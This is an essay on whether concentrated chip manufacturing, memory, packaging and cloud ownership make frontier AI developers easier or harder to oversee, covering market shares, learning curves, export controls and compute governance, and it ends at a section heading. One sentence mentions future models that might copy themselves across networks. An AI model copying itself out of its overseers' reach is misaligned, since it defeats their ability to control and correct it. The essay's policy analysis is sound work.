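# Whether hardware concentration makes frontier AI developers easier or harder to oversee

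## The chips, data centres and companies behind frontier AI, and what overseeing them means

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In late 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). They depend on compute, the computing capacity used to train and run the models, which analysts measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Economists call the markets for this hardware concentrated because a handful of companies design and manufacture the most advanced AI chips, and another handful own most of the data centres that house them.

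Policy researchers disagree about whether this concentration helps or hinders government oversight. Some argue that it helps because officials have few firms to watch. Those firms also depend on the same few suppliers, so a rule imposed on the suppliers affects every firm. Others argue that it hinders oversight because companies this large can influence the rules and officials that should constrain them.

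The view that concentrated hardware makes frontier AI developers easier to oversee owes much to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares compute with the other things a developer needs, chiefly data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects that an inspector can count and an owner can keep others from using. Large clusters draw enough power to be detectable, and very few companies make the chips. The paper also lists the centralisation of power among the dangers of governing AI through hardware, which is the worry behind the opposing view. How far either view holds depends partly on which companies one considers, since market shares differ a good deal from one stage of production to the next.

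### From lithography machines to finished chips

Lithography is the step in which a machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the machines that use it. According to Sastry and colleagues, developing these machines took several decades and billions of dollars. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives net sales of €32.7 billion, up 15.6% on the year before, and an order backlog of €38.8 billion. According to *Lithography systems*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, ASML sold only 300 new and 27 refurbished lithography systems of all kinds in 2025, and its customers are chip and memory makers such as TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Some analysts think a manufacturer could make high-end chips without EUV, at a large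 loss of efficiency, so ASML's monopoly may not cover every way of making them.

Foundries buy these machines and manufacture chips that other companies design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates the business. The market research firm TrendForce, in *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), put its share of foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for the Chinese foundry SMIC. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported that this was a record for TSMC and that the ten largest foundries together took 96.5%. Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share at 73%.

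TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. IDC (2026) uses a wider definition that includes companies that manufacture their own designs, and expects TSMC to hold 44% in 2026. A narrower definition counts only the newer generations of technology, which manufacturers label with smaller numbers of nanometres. Sastry and colleagues cite figures showing that TSMC had about 90% of the foundry market at 10 nanometres and below in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. The narrower figure is more relevant to AI, because Nvidia cannot move its orders to a factory that makes display drivers.

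An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies make it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% in the second quarter of 2026 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so market shares can shift quickly even when the suppliers stay the same. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

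Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC calls its version of the process CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Packaging and memory, more than processor wafers, therefore limited how many AI chips the industry could make that year. A control point is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that a rule there reaches everyone further down. In 2025, a rule on HBM or packaging would have fallen almost entirely on AI chips, while a rule on advanced wafers would have fallen mostly on other products.

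Chip designers decide what the foundries make, and Nvidia is by far the largest designer. To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and software, which also affect what a chip can do, so two fleets with the same total may perform quite differently.

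In this unit, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all designers together had sold about 20 million, which gives Nvidia roughly 65%. Google's TPU chips come next with almost 4 million, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei supply most of the rest. An older, often repeated figure of over 90% for Nvidia covers graphics processors for data centres and leaves out Google's chips. Huawei is the main Chinese alternative, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

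### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Most finished chips go to the hyperscalers, the five largest owners of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google at around a quarter of the total, about 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI bases these figures on company accounts and analysts' estimates, and assigns ownership informally. Some data centres belong partly to outside investors, and some of the chips were not yet installed at the end of the year.

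Frontier AI developers differ in whether they own the compute they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division work mainly on hardware that their parent companies own, while OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of theirs. In 2025 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor.

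Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five developers was using for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The ranges in the table below are 90% intervals, meaning that under Epoch AI's model the true figure has a 90% chance of falling inside them. The last two columns give each median as a percentage of the five-firm total, and the square of that percentage.

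| Developer | Median (thousand H100-equivalents) | 90% range (thousand) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10% | 101 |

The evidence is better for some rows than for others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had an electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gave 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI, as a competitor, has reasons to skew that number. The ranges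 for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither parent company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and other uses, such as ranking advertisements. Epoch AI also had to decide whether to count the machines that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could change those two estimates by 10 to 25%.

The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Adding up the squared column gives an HHI of about 2,220 for the five developers. A market of N equal firms has an HHI of 10,000 divided by N, so the five developers are as concentrated as a market of about 4.5 equal firms.

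This result is more robust than the table might suggest, because the index stays between about 2,060 and 2,810 for every combination of values inside Epoch AI's ranges. That is equivalent to between 4.9 and 3.6 equal firms. An index for five firms cannot fall below 2,000, so a value of 2,220 mostly indicates that the five are fairly even in size. The calculation leaves out the Chinese developers, the in-house AI work of Amazon and Microsoft, and all smaller developers, and adding them would lower the index. Epoch AI (2026) has so far covered only developers in the United States. Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability, since the developers with the most chips may not have the best models.

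The five do not use most of the world's AI compute either. The median estimates of their compute add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025 if new chips take three months to install, which puts the five at a little under 40%. (If installation takes six months, the total is about 12 million and their share is about half.) The rest serves smaller developers, recommendation systems and AI outside language. That may change, because OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world total tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two firms that start with 20% of the total and keep up that pace reach roughly 80% within five years.

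### Learning, judging and compelling

Oversight is an outside authority's ability to learn what a firm does, judge it, and compel a change. An authority can have any one of these abilities without the others. It may know that a developer is training a very large model but lack the staff to tell whether the model is dangerous. It may reach a sound judgement but have no legal power to act on it. Or it may have the power to fine a developer or halt a release but never learn of the conduct that would justify doing so.

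Of the three abilities, hardware helps with learning and compelling more than with judging. Sastry and colleagues divide the possible uses of compute in governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility corresponds to learning, since records of chips and data centres show who could train a frontier model, and reports from cloud companies could show who is doing so. Enforcement corresponds to compelling, for example when a supplier withholds chips from a firm that breaks the law. Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others, which is industrial policy more than oversight. None of the three uses corresponds to judging. The amount of compute used to train a general-purpose model is a rough guide to how much risk it may carry, and some laws therefore attach duties to models above a set amount, but somebody has to test a particular model to find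 out whether it will help someone build a weapon.

The pessimistic view depends on regulatory capture, in which an industry's own actions steadily shift its regulation towards its interest and away from the public's. This definition is narrower than everyday usage. It excludes single favourable decisions, rules that suit both the industry and the public, and bad rules that result from officials' own mistakes.

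Firms also persuade regulators legitimately, and they often know more about their products than any official does. A regulator has been persuaded rather than captured if it would have made the same decision had the same argument come from someone with nothing to gain or offer, alongside the best evidence on the other side. For example, a developer might ask a regulator to drop a safety test and supply data showing that the test has never caught a dangerous model. If an independent laboratory repeats the work and gets the same result, the regulator has good reason to agree, however much money the developer saves. If the regulator agrees because nobody on its staff can check the data, or because its senior officials hope to work for the developer, and it keeps doing so against the public interest, that is capture. The two are hard to distinguish in practice because nobody observes the decision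 the regulator would otherwise have made, so an outcome that pleases the industry is weak evidence of capture by itself.

### The most concentrated stage and the most worrying one

The stages with the fewest firms are the ones that make chips. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which gives that market an HHI of 10,000. Market shares from TrendForce give foundries an HHI of over 5,300, and those from Counterpoint Research give makers of high-bandwidth memory about 3,900. Frontier developers have an HHI of 2,220, and even that is too high because it counts only the top five.

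Yet the conduct that worries regulators takes place at the developers. Sastry and colleagues mention models that could help design new pathogens or computer viruses, and future models that might copy themselves from one network to another. They add that such dangers can arise even when a company uses a model only internally. TSMC and ASML have no part in decisions about how models are used. They can give a regulator an accurate count of machines and chips, but that count becomes less informative at each step towards the model. For example, Google's total of 5 million H100-equivalents is fairly easy to estimate, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, and the company does not publish how much of the rest goes to Google DeepMind.

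The online essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates concentration in AI development, in the hosting of AI services, and in control over what the systems do. It argues that a few firms can dominate development and hosting while millions of users still direct the systems. A commenter objected that the three form a chain, because whoever holds the hardware can cut off everyone else. The author replied that a company like Amazon depends on its customers' money and has contracts to honour, so it could not do this without serious harm to itself. Both points have merit, since the hyperscalers' 71% share lets them cut off other companies' models but gives them little say in how those companies train them.

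A government that wants to cut off a developer's access to compute needs the cooperation of the company that owns the chips, which may have interests of its own. Google designs chips, owns more AI compute than any other company, trains frontier models and rents capacity to Anthropic. If a regulator asked Google to suspend Anthropic's access, it would be relying on one frontier developer to restrict a competitor.

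## Why so few companies make advanced chips

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and TSMC takes almost three quarters of foundry revenue. Governments can act through such companies only while there are few of them, so it matters whether their position is temporary or follows from the economics of chipmaking. Chipmaking favours large producers because chips get cheaper as a company gains experience in making them, and because factories cost so much that only a company with very large sales can pay for one.

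### How experience lowers costs

Economists describe the effect of experience with a learning curve. If a firm's first unit costs c1 and the firm has made Q units so far, the cost of a further unit is

c(Q) = c1 × Q^(−b)

The exponent b sets the steepness of the curve. Each time cumulative output doubles, unit cost falls to 2^(−b) of its previous level. The percentage drop per doubling, called the learning rate, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

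In chipmaking this effect comes mainly from yield, the share of finished chips that work. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips are faulty, so a higher yield lowers the cost of each working chip. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be faulty when a chip first goes into production, and that experience can bring this below 10%. It also cites an OECD estimate that yield accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of one type of memory chip in 1982.

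Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 100 chips. At a yield of 10%, each working chip costs $1,000, and at 90% it costs $111. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, this ninefold fall takes almost ten doublings, or about a 900-fold increase in cumulative output. Yield can't rise above 100%, so these savings run out as a product matures, and a late entrant can eventually catch up on an old chip.

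Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that chipmakers learn through deliberate work to improve yields and reduce costs, not through production volume alone. They also found that some of the knowledge is specific to the plant where engineers develop a process, and that the firm loses it when it moves the process elsewhere. A rival that buys the same machines must therefore still do much of this work itself.

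A leader that has made 16 times as many chips as an entrant is four doublings ahead. At a 20% learning rate, the leader's unit cost under the formula is 0.8^4, or 41%, of the entrant's. If the leader sets its price at 60% of the entrant's cost, it keeps almost a third of the price as margin, while an entrant that matches the price loses 40 cents for every dollar it spends on production.

### What memory chips show about learning from rivals

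This example assumes that the entrant learns nothing from the leader. Irwin and Klenow tested that assumption on DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. They used quarterly figures from the consulting firm Dataquest on average prices and each firm's shipments from 1974 to 1992. The data covered 32 firms and seven generations of chip, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits.

Firms keep their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices. In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce in light of its rivals' output, and firms with larger market shares have larger markups. They assumed that buyers purchase 1.8% less when the price rises by 1%, which implies that a firm with 18% of the market has a marginal cost 10% below the market price. This figure subtracts the future savings the firm expects from gaining experience, which is why a firm may sell a new chip for less than it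 currently costs to make.

They then measured a firm's experience as its own cumulative output, plus a fraction of the output of other firms in the same country and another fraction of the output of foreign firms. If these fractions, the spillovers, were both zero, firms would learn only from their own production. If both were one, all firms would share a single pool of experience.

The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27% across chip generations. Analysts at the time commonly used 28%, which came from comparing average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975. The two spillover fractions averaged 0.28 for domestic rivals and 0.32 for foreign ones, so a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and the rival's nationality made no clear difference. Japanese firms learned no faster than others, although many commentators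 had attributed Japan's success to a steeper learning curve.

With a spillover of one third, the leader's experience in the worked example becomes 16 + 1/3, or 16.3 units, and the entrant's becomes 1 + 16/3, or 6.3 units. The leader now has only 2.6 times as much experience, and its unit cost is about 74% of the entrant's. However large its lead in output, the leader could never have more than three times the entrant's experience, so its cost advantage could never exceed 30%.

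That advantage may still deter entry, but a subsidy or a cheaper workforce can offset it much more easily. Spillovers also add up across rivals. The rest of the world typically produced more than three times as much as any single firm, so a typical firm learned more in total from its competitors than from its own production.

Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chip clearly lowered the cost of making the next in only two of seven cases. Consistent with this, seven firms without experience in 16-kilobit chips began making 64-kilobit ones, while five firms left. Product cycles lasted three to five years, so a leader had to earn much of its advantage again with each generation.

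The averages are more reliable than the estimates for single chip generations. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with output, the average learning rate changed only slightly, to 18%. But the rate for the 1-megabit chip dropped from 18% to 1%, and the rate for the 4-megabit chip rose from 19% to 32%. Because output rises over time, the data can't fully separate the effect of experience from that of general technical progress. The sample also leaves out companies such as IBM that made memory only for their own computers.

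### Newer estimates for processors

Memory chips are a standard commodity, but the processors that foundries make for Nvidia or Google differ by customer and generation. The working paper *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) studies chips other than memory. It uses 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey in which chip designers reported what they paid foundries for wafers between 2004 and 2019. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers that companies without factories order.

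Their estimate of the learning rate depends heavily on how widely experience is assumed to spread. It is 4.5% if a foundry learns only from making the same technology, and 12.4% if experience also carries over between its technologies. If foundries also learn from those in other countries, the estimate rises to 22.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 28%.

Estimates of how much late entrants learned depend on whether a model includes spillovers, meaning what they learned from the leading firms. Chinese wafers at 90 nanometres entered the market at lower prices than those from Taiwan and Japan, and their prices then fell more slowly. In a model without spillovers, the slow decline implies that Chinese foundries learned little. When spillovers are included, part of the low starting price is explained by what the foundries had already learned from the leaders. The prices may also partly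 reflect subsidies in the early years, which Goldberg and colleagues could not rule out, although other late entrants showed the same pattern.

In this last version, a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own output as from output abroad. That is a much smaller spillover than Irwin and Klenow found. For each result, the table gives the leader's unit cost as a percentage of the entrant's in a market with one leader and one entrant.

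| Leader's cumulative output relative to the entrant's | 20% learning, no spillover | 20% learning, one-third spillover | 22.3% learning, one-seventh spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 80% | 90% | 83% |
| 4 times | 64% | 82% | 70% |
| 16 times | 41% | 74% | 56% |
| 64 times | 26% | 71% | 51% |

With either spillover, the leader gains most of its advantage by the time it has made 16 times as many chips as an entrant, and quadrupling that lead adds little. An entrant that reaches even a modest scale can therefore close much of the gap, if it can survive its losses until then.

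Goldberg and colleagues also found that each wafer a foundry makes with one technology gives it about 18% as much experience with another technology as making a wafer with that technology would. A foundry that has made a million wafers with older technologies therefore starts a new one as if it had already made about 180,000 wafers with it. This favours established foundries more than Irwin and Klenow's results suggest. TSMC's managers similarly told investors that an improved version of their 7-nanometre process would build on what they had learned from the original.

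These numbers are less certain than the confidence interval implies. The survey records each foundry's country but not its company, so the model treats each country as a single firm. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a set of slides by Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues (2025), gave an earlier estimate of the learning rate of 44%, about twice the current figure. The data also end in 2019, before most production with EUV machines. It is fairly safe to conclude that foundries learn mainly from their own output and partly from others, but the exact proportions could change again.

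Spillovers also depend on people and companies choosing to share knowledge. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that knowledge spreads through equipment makers such as ASML, which work with several foundries, and through chip designers that place orders in more than one country. Licensing, foreign investment and the recruitment of engineers may contribute too. They found no country other than the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. A government or company that blocks these channels can therefore deprive an entrant of much of the knowledge it would otherwise gain for free.

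### From falling costs to few firms

In *Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies* (1988), Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that a small initial advantage tends to grow when most of what a firm learns from production stays inside the firm. The firm with lower costs sells more, gains experience faster and lowers its costs further, so the market can end up with a few firms or only one. This tendency weakens as firms learn more from each other.

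The leader also has a reason to charge less than it could, since every extra sale lowers its future costs. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC in 1987, used this strategy at Texas Instruments in the late 1960s. In an interview quoted by Goldberg and colleagues, he recalled cutting prices every quarter "even when the market did not demand lower price", and said that the company's market share kept growing. Their model suggests that foundries still do this. If foundries had ignored how experience lowers costs, prices between 2004 and 2019 would have been about 9% higher in Taiwan and 2% to 6% higher elsewhere. Such pricing benefits customers but makes it harder for new companies to enter the market.

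Irwin and Klenow point to two opposing effects of market share that the economist Nancy Stokey identified. A firm with a large market share captures more of the benefit of learning, so it has a stronger reason to expand output. It also has more market power, which gives it a reason to restrict output and raise prices. A concentrated chip industry may therefore serve its customers better or worse than a competitive one.

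Fixed costs, like learning, favor chipmakers that produce at high volume. A new chip factory costs on the order of $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). The cost has risen with successive generations, and Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, holds that it doubles about every four years. Suppose that a $20 billion factory can process 40,000 wafers a month and stays competitive for five years. If it runs at full capacity, the building and equipment add about $8,300 to the cost of each wafer. At a quarter of capacity, they add about $33,000. An entrant without enough customers to fill its factory therefore pays more per wafer, even if its yields match the leader's.

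The growth of AI may not solve this problem, even though a larger market can support more factories. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why. In a simple version of Sutton's model, N equal firms compete in a market with total sales of S, and each earns S/N² before it pays a fixed cost F. New firms enter until this profit just covers F, so N = √(S/F). With sales of $100 billion and a fixed cost of $4 billion, the market supports five firms. If sales quadruple and the fixed cost stays the same, it supports ten.

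But firms in some industries choose how much to spend on quality. When buyers strongly prefer the best product, a larger market makes it worthwhile to spend more on research and better factories, and competitors must match that spending or leave. If the fixed cost in the example also quadruples, to $16 billion, the market still supports only five firms. Advanced chipmaking fits this case fairly well, because AI developers pay a high price for extra speed and each generation requires more expensive equipment.

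### Leaders change, but the field narrows

Learning and fixed costs explain why there are few firms, but they don't guarantee that the same firm stays ahead. In memory chips, Japanese firms took the lead from American firms in the 1980s, and Korean firms took it from them in the 1990s. Korean companies still had over 80% of the market for high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Trade agreements and government support affected these shifts, but so did the fact that little learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next, which gave challengers a fairly fresh start each time.

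The number of firms fell at the same time. Of the 32 companies in Irwin and Klenow's data, 16 were American, 10 Japanese, 3 South Korean and 3 European, and on average 18 of them made any given type of chip. Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix now make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and Micron were among the 32 companies, as was Hyundai, whose memory business became SK Hynix. SK Hynix recently lost market share to Samsung, so positions within this group can still shift.

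Processors followed a similar course. Intel had the most advanced manufacturing for decades, until TSMC overtook it in the late 2010s. GlobalFoundries, another large foundry, stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018 because of the cost, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the main competitors at the leading edge. Production has also become more concentrated geographically. Goldberg and colleagues calculated an HHI from countries' shares instead of firms' and found that it rose from about 650 to about 2,735 over roughly two decades.

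Past turnover is weaker evidence of open competition than it first appears. In the 1980s, a new generation of chips attracted new companies, some with no experience of making the previous one. Since then, the challengers have mostly been established manufacturers that already had factories, engineers and customers. An incumbent can lose its lead by mishandling a new process, as Intel did, but its replacement is likely to be one of the few remaining manufacturers.

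### New chip designers, the same foundry

Chip design is much easier to enter than chip manufacturing. Companies that designed and manufactured their own chips dominated the industry in the 1970s and 1980s, but most chip companies now leave manufacturing to foundries. A new designer still has to pay for engineers and software, but it can rely on a foundry's manufacturing experience instead of building up its own.

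Google has gone furthest in developing its own AI chips. Broadcom, which helps it turn its TPU designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because Google was also moving to more powerful chips. That is about a third of Nvidia's expected average quarterly output, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or just under 6 million a quarter.

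Google also used to keep these chips in its own data centres, but it now sells some to other companies. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* describes the first sales to an outside customer. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reported that by July 2026 Google was selling TPUs for other companies to install on their own premises, although it still kept most for itself. In October OpenAI announced plans to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first other large cloud company to offer them. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google’s TPU Moment*, adds that a stock-market filing by Anthropic tied roughly $400 billion of its compute spending commitments to these chips. Much of this demand consists of promised future purchases, so it is better evidence of what buyers expect than of current market shares.

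Amazon, the next largest entrant of this kind, is also widening the supply of its Trainium chips, according to the Japanese trade article *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (クラウド Watch, 2026). The head of Google Cloud told investors in September that Google's TPU business was twice as large as that of its closest rival among the hyperscalers (ServerNews, *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*, 2026). This is Google's own claim about its lead, so it deserves some caution. Meta and Microsoft also design AI chips, but Epoch AI estimates that they make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

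Nvidia has an advantage in learning by doing that does not depend on manufacturing. Frontier developers push its chips to their limits and expose problems in its software, CUDA, and Nvidia uses what it learns to improve both the software and the next generation of hardware. Large customers such as Google and Anthropic can now give the same feedback on TPUs, but smaller chip designers have a harder time closing the gap.

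Custom chips reduce Nvidia's share but not the industry's dependence on TSMC. Google and Amazon compete with Nvidia for the same advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which limited production in 2025. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that the company would raise its forecast if it could secure more supply (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Tan also worried about whether customers would have data centres ready for the chips. The new designers are among the richest companies in the world, and two of them already own large shares of AI compute, so their entry spreads chip design across more companies but strengthens the hyperscalers.

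### Chinese chipmakers behind export controls

Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC challenge the existing supply chain more directly, because they are trying to build a separate one. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than 5-nanometre-class processes until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's Rubin chips use.

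SMIC's yield problems illustrate the learning curve. Defects fall on a wafer roughly at random, so the chance that a chip has none shrinks exponentially as its area grows. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. Huawei reduced the area of its processor dies, the separate pieces of silicon in a chip, from about 6.65 square centimetres in 2025 to about 4 in 2026. Epoch AI thinks it did so to raise yields. If SMIC had 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the smaller die would raise the yield from 14% to 30%. A foundry with only 0.1 defects per square centimetre would go from 51% to 67%, a proportionally much smaller gain, and could more easily afford to make large dies.

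SMIC's yields appear to be low. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that about four in five AI chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, miss their targets, while yields in TSMC's test runs for its 2-nanometre process have exceeded 60%. At equal wafer costs, a working chip would be about three times as expensive at a 20% yield as at a 60% yield. The comparison is rough because chip sizes differ and Cambricon can sell some of the chips that miss their targets as lower-grade products.

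Even so, China's supply of advanced wafers is growing quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of dies for its Ascend AI chips. TrendForce reports that another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, has also moved into advanced production under pressure from central and local governments.

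Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 of them will use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. The others rely on slower memory, smuggled parts, or foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before controls tightened in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

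The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to fill the gap. In *China's CXMT is set to challenge DRAM*, SemiAnalysis expects it to compete increasingly with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. CXMT was devoting about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis estimates this will reach 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

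Export controls slow Chinese firms' learning by blocking foreign equipment and expertise, which have been important to every late entrant. They also help that learning by giving Huawei and SMIC customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia and TSMC, and those orders provide the experience that lowers costs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei can learn what to fix from failures like this. The evidence for 2026 suggests that the loss of equipment matters more for now, but Chinese producers are unlikely to disappear because their home market is protected.

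### Which positions look durable

ASML's position looks the most secure. Epoch AI does not expect China to succeed in developing advanced lithography before 2030. A rival would need to master technology that took ASML and its suppliers decades to develop, and it would have few customers to practise with.

TSMC's lead in manufacturing is also likely to last for several years, though it is less secure. Samsung and Intel can buy EUV machines and already run advanced factories, so neither faces the barrier that holds back SMIC, but they lack TSMC's volume. TSMC's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about 12 times Samsung's. If its cumulative output of a new technology were also 12 times Samsung's, the estimates by Goldberg and colleagues would put TSMC's unit cost at about 58% of Samsung's. This probably overstates the gap, because Samsung also gains experience from making chips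 for its own products. Intel began volume production on its newest process, 18A, in late 2025 with its own processors, which also gives it experience before outside customers commit. Large orders from a few AI chip designers could help either company, and designers who want a second supplier have a reason to place them.

The small group of memory producers looks more likely to last than any one producer's place in it. CXMT is the company most likely to become a fourth large producer, though at first it would mainly supply Chinese customers. Nvidia's share of chip design is the least secure of these positions because Google's output is growing quickly. A rule that applies only to Nvidia will probably cover a shrinking part of the market, while a rule applied at TSMC would also reach Google, Amazon and most other designers outside China.

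## What a regulator can do with a few chip and cloud suppliers

Policy researchers use the term "compute governance" for regulating AI developers through their hardware. The usual version of the approach comes from a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, five of whom then worked at OpenAI. They argue that compute suits regulation because large clusters are easy to detect, chips are easy to count and withhold, and a few suppliers hold most of the information and control a regulator would need.

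Sastry and colleagues think that waiting until a model is finished and then policing its use, as regulators do with most products, would fail for the most dangerous models. A finished model can run on a small number of chips, and a thief can copy it, so regulators couldn't be sure of finding every copy. Training a frontier model takes far more hardware, which gives regulators a better chance of finding the developer before the model exists. Rules on AI chips could also be narrow, because they would cover few chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

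Supporters of compute governance often compare it with the control of nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their exports, monitors goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas several stages of the chip supply chain have only one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably runs at only two or three plants, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

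The comparison with uranium is fair for production, but chips are harder to trace once they leave the factory. Uranium gives off radiation that detectors can pick up. Scher and Thiergart note that a stolen AI chip looks much like any other computer part from a distance, so it would be hard to find again. Oversight therefore depends heavily on never losing track of the chips.

### Recording chips from the factory to the data centre

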